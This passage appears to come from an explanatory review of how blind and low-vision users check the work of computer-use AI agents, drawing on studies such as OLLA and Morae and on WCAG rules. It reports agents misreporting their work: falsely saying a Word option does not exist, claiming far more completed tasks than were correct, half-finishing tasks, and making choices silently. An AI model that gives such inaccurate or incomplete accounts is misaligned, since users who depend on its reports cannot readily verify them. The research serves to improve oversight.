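The user presses a keyboard shortcut in any program and gives OLLA a command in ordinary language. At each step, OLLA sends the model a screenshot and the accessibility tree. The model returns a short reason and an action that names the control and its role, such as a button or a menu item. OLLA gives audio feedback after each action and when the task is done. Participants could follow its progress and review its actions without looking at the screen.

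The researchers don't report how often participants reviewed these actions or how many mistakes they noticed. In interviews afterwards, participants said they wanted the agent to explain what had changed after an action, help when they were stuck, and consult them before doing anything hard to check or undo. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Some avoided giving it banking tasks, passwords or personal documents.

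In one run, a participant asked for custom margins in Word. The agent missed the setting and reported that there was no such option, although Word has one. Such a claim is hard to check from a text log. A log that reads "Clicked Layout. Clicked Margins. No custom option found" may list the clicks correctly even though its conclusion is wrong. A sighted user could look at a screenshot of the open menu and see the option at the bottom. A blind user would have to open the menu and listen to its items, or already know the option was there. Someone who believed the agent might give up on a task they could have done themselves.

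Partial successes may be even easier to miss. When asked to set the font to Arial and the size to 14, agents sometimes changed only the font. Another agent added a page number to the footer but aligned it to the right instead of the centre. A screen reader can report font size and alignment, but the user usually has to ask. A user who gets a true message such as "Page number added" has no reason to ask about the alignment.

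Participants used OpenAI's GPT-5, which completed 52.5% of the commands and partly completed another 34.3%. When the researchers ran the same commands with four other models, success rates ranged from 37.9% to 48.5%. All of these models are now behind the best available. The results also cover only tasks that participants were willing to delegate, and some participants stopped trying certain kinds of task after repeated failures. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but people may then have less reason to check.

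OLLA's participants all relied on screen readers, so the study doesn't cover people who read an enlarged screen. Eight participants are also too few to estimate how common their preferences are.

### Morae and the choices users don't hear about

A text history can fail to show that the user had a choice. In a study for *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025), four screen reader users tried a browser agent for everyday web tasks for a week. Two were totally blind and two were legally blind, a category that includes people with some useful sight. The agent showed its reasoning and actions as a numbered list, and the researchers gave participants written instructions for reading it step by step.

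Participants made 576 requests that the agent could in principle have carried out. It reported completing 484 of them, but the researchers judged that it had done so correctly in only 189. The other 295 fell into three groups:

- In 113 cases, it made a clear mistake, such as adding an item as the cheapest without sorting by price.
- In 107 cases, the request left something open, such as a travel date or what "best" meant, and the agent didn't ask.
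- In 75 cases, several options fitted the request and the agent picked one, for example when several flavours of sparkling water had the same lowest price.

Some users might have been happy with the result in the last group, so counting all 295 as failures is strict. But they could hardly object to a choice they didn't know about. The researchers interviewed participants about some of their tasks, and in 95% of the cases where the agent hadn't asked about an ambiguous choice, participants hadn't realised there were several valid options. The numbered history listed the option the agent selected but not the alternatives, and it seldom showed accurately whether an action had worked.

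The researchers then built Morae, an agent that tries to pause when the user needs to make a choice. It describes the options and creates a form with labelled fields that a screen reader can navigate. It also plays different sounds for clicking, typing, asking a question and completing an action. The user can tell from these sounds that the agent is still working, but not whether it clicked on Friday or Saturday.

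Ten blind and low-vision people used shopping, calendar and document websites to compare Morae with TaxyAI, the agent it was based on, and with OpenAI's Operator.

| Average | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Time per task | 56 seconds | 87 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Awareness of the agent's actions, from 1 to 7 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| Awareness of the results, from 1 to 7 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 6.4 |

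Participants completed more tasks with Morae and felt better informed, though each task took longer because they had decisions to make. The ratings measure how aware participants felt, and the researchers didn't test whether participants could tell a successful run from a failed one. The tasks also came from a set in which half were chosen because the agent should pause during them, which suited Morae.

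Participants couldn't explore Operator's browser with their screen readers because it ran on a remote computer, which streamed the view to them as images. They found it easy to give Operator instructions but hard to check the result independently. One participant said they "often felt uncertain" whether a change had taken effect.

Morae's pauses can't replace a check afterwards. In a separate test, Morae paused at the right step in about 70% of the tasks that needed a pause. In the rest, users may wrongly assume there was nothing to decide because the agent didn't ask.

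### Descriptions of screenshots

A model can turn a screenshot into text that a screen reader can speak, such as "The search form shows Leeds to York, Saturday 12 December, one adult." This gives blind users access to a record they otherwise couldn't use, but they have to decide whether to believe the description.

In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) measured how well blind people notice unreliable descriptions. Fifteen screen-reader users each heard descriptions of nine images, including a medicine bottle, a graph and a room. They had four minutes per image to point out anything that seemed wrong, speculative or a matter of opinion. They got a single description for some images and nine descriptions, three from each of three models, for others. The nine came either as a list or as a combined version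 with a summary of where the models agreed and disagreed.

| Average per image | One description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims participants flagged | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Perceived reliability, from 1 to 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

With one description, participants had little information to judge it by and most often flagged a lack of detail. With several, they relied almost entirely on contradictions between them. Nine descriptions also contain more errors than one, so the nearly fivefold increase doesn't mean that people became five times better at finding errors. The researchers also chose difficult or ambiguous images, and a sharp screenshot of a date field should be easier for a model to read than a blurred photo of a bottle.

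Still, the results suggest that people have few ways to notice a mistake in a single fluent description. Nine descriptions of each of 13 screenshots would make 117, too many to listen to, so a reviewer would need the summary of disagreements or would have to choose one important image.

In *Misfitting With AI* (2024), some blind people switched between apps to check a result but were left uncertain when the apps gave conflicting answers. Participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) checked an AI tool's descriptions of scenes or locations more often than text it had read aloud, though they wanted a sighted person or several tools to confirm medication labels and test dates. Screenshots consist largely of text, so people may accept descriptions of them too readily.

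Agreement between AI tools can be misleading. Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It*, observed twelve blind people using AI tools to analyse or format spreadsheets. All of them checked the results, and nine asked a second model. Sometimes both models gave the same wrong answer, which gave participants false confidence. Of the 18 errors the researchers saw, 15 were in visual work such as charts and coloured cells, and participants missed about half of these. Some of the tools received only a screenshot of part of the spreadsheet, so they couldn't find errors elsewhere in it.

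The risk is greatest when the agent's own model writes the description. If the agent read the page correctly but clicked Saturday by accident, the same model might well identify the selected date correctly from the screenshot. If the agent misread the calendar, the model is likely to misread it again. In an invented example, the agent's model repeats its own misreading 60% of the time, while an unrelated model misreads the date 5% of the time. Out of 100 such errors, the agent's model would leave about 60 undetected and the unrelated model about five.

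The description can also repeat the agent's error if the model also receives the agent's commentary. If a program sends it the sentence "I'll choose Friday" along with the image, the model may report a Friday that isn't there. Some participants in the spreadsheet study started a new chat to avoid this influence. It's also safer to ask "What date is in the date field?" than "Is the ticket for Friday?", because the first question doesn't suggest an answer.

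Morae runs its agent on OpenAI's GPT-4o and lets users request a visual check from a different model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. This is a sensible design, but the researchers don't report how often the second model caught a mistake, and models from different companies can still fail in similar ways.

An accessible web page is an alternative to a continuous description of the screen. *HIDAgent* (2026) presents a prototype that repeatedly captures the screen, identifies its controls with a vision model and rebuilds them as such a page. A user could go straight to the date field without listening to a paragraph about the whole screen. The vision model can still misread something, and the page can fall behind the real screen.

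### Accessibility trees and the application itself

The accessibility tree provides text without a model having to interpret a screenshot. If the tree lists the button "Saturday 12 December" as selected, a program can copy those words into the log. They stay the same even if the agent misreads the page, so they are a better check on the agent than a description by the same model.

A full tree is too long to listen to, but software could compare the trees before and after each step and report only the difference. For the misclick, it might report "Date changed from empty to Saturday 12 December". OLLA already saves a tree at every step, so it has the necessary data. No one seems to have tested whether such entries help blind people catch errors. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) likewise doesn't assume that blind readers can practically check its prototype's answers, even though the prototype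 keeps the source document and the data behind each one.

These entries would have the same gaps and errors that Liu and colleagues warn about in the tree. A web page may also add a price or an error message to the tree only after the user scrolls or opens a menu. A description may be the only text available for purely visual details, such as whether a chart's legend covers its bars.

Opening the application is usually the most direct check. A user who opens a train ticket the agent bought can listen to its date without relying on the agent's log or another model's description. They can also look for things that nobody recorded, such as an insurance charge. In *More Than Just Access* (2026), a participant caught an AI tool's measurement error because they knew the subject. Someone who ordered a train ticket can similarly catch a wrong date because they know which day they wanted.

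To check the result directly, the user needs access to the same page or file. If the agent works in the user's own browser, their screen reader can reach the page. It couldn't with Operator, which streamed images instead. The application also has to be accessible, and people may have turned to an agent because it wasn't. The page shows only its current state, so a user who finds the wrong date on a ticket still needs a log to learn whether the agent chose it.

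### What accessibility standards require

The World Wide Web Consortium's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2 apply to a trace shown on a web page. Level A is the basic level, and many laws and organisations require Level AA, which includes all of Level A's requirements.

| Requirement | What it asks for | Example in a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Non-text content (A) | A text alternative that serves the same purpose as the image | "Search form, date field: Sat 12 Dec", not just "Screenshot 6" |
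| Status messages (AA) | Messages about results, progress or errors that assistive technology can announce without moving the user's focus | "Step 5 finished. Date is now Saturday 12 December." |
| Use of colour (A) | Colour is not the only way to convey information | "Not met" beside a red requirement |
| Contrast (AA) | At least 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text and 3 to 1 for large text | Readable text in the log |
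| Non-text contrast (AA) | At least 3 to 1 for controls and for graphics needed to understand the content | A visible ring around the agent's click |
| Resize text (AA) | Text can double in size without loss of content or function | A log that still works at 200% |

The first requirement has some exceptions, such as decorative images. A screenshot used as evidence isn't decorative, so its text alternative needs to include the facts a reviewer would look for. Automatic accessibility checkers can detect a missing text alternative but generally can't tell whether an existing one is correct, so a page could pass even if a screenshot shows Saturday and its text alternative reads Friday.

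Status messages matter most while the agent is running. If a developer marks part of a page as a "live region", the screen reader announces changes there while the user reads something else. Patapati cautions that live regions must be implemented correctly and don't work equally well in every browser and screen reader. A spoken message is gone once the user has heard it, so the same text should stay in the log.

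Patapati's benchmark for assistive agents, NeXUI, requires agents to explain every action and forbids them from claiming a change before it appears in the interface. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 44% of 25 test tasks and scored 0.74 for its explanations. The benchmark had no human participants, so the score doesn't show whether a blind person would have found the explanations useful.

WCAG defines contrast as (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05), where L₁ and L₂ are the brightness of the lighter and darker colours on a scale from 0 to 1. Pure yellow has a brightness of about 0.93, so a yellow mark on a white page has a contrast of only 1.07 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for pure red. A dark outline would make yellow highlights like those in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiments much easier to find.

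The contrast rule exempts text in pictures that contain other significant visual content, as most screenshots do. If a website shows a fee in pale grey, a trace can meet the rule even though its screenshot shows the fee in the same pale grey. A person with low vision would need the fee in the text log as well.

### What a text-only record gains and loses

Removing screenshots from a trace affects people differently:

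| Reviewer | Gains from a text-only record | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Screen-reader user | No unlabelled images to get past; can search and move through everything | Nothing to show a sighted helper or a second model later |
| Magnifier user | Sharp text at any size, in colours they can read | Can't use their own sight to check the page's appearance or layout |
| Sighted user | Can search and copy exact values | Can't take in a page at a glance or notice something the text omits |

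When a product stops saving screenshots, blind users lose a way to have someone else check what the agent did. If they later suspect a mistake, a friend can look at the original screenshot and notice a detail the agent left out, such as a date. If the log contains only the agent's sentences, the friend has nothing more to check than the user already had. The user may not want to show a friend their screen for privacy reasons, but that should be their choice.

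For all three groups, the loss is smaller if the text includes values reported by the application. An accessible log for the train booking could put three short lines together:

- Requested: Friday.
- Agent's intention: Friday 11 December.
- Date on the page: Saturday 12 December.

A screen-reader user would hear the contradiction without switching windows, and a magnifier user could probably keep all three lines in view.
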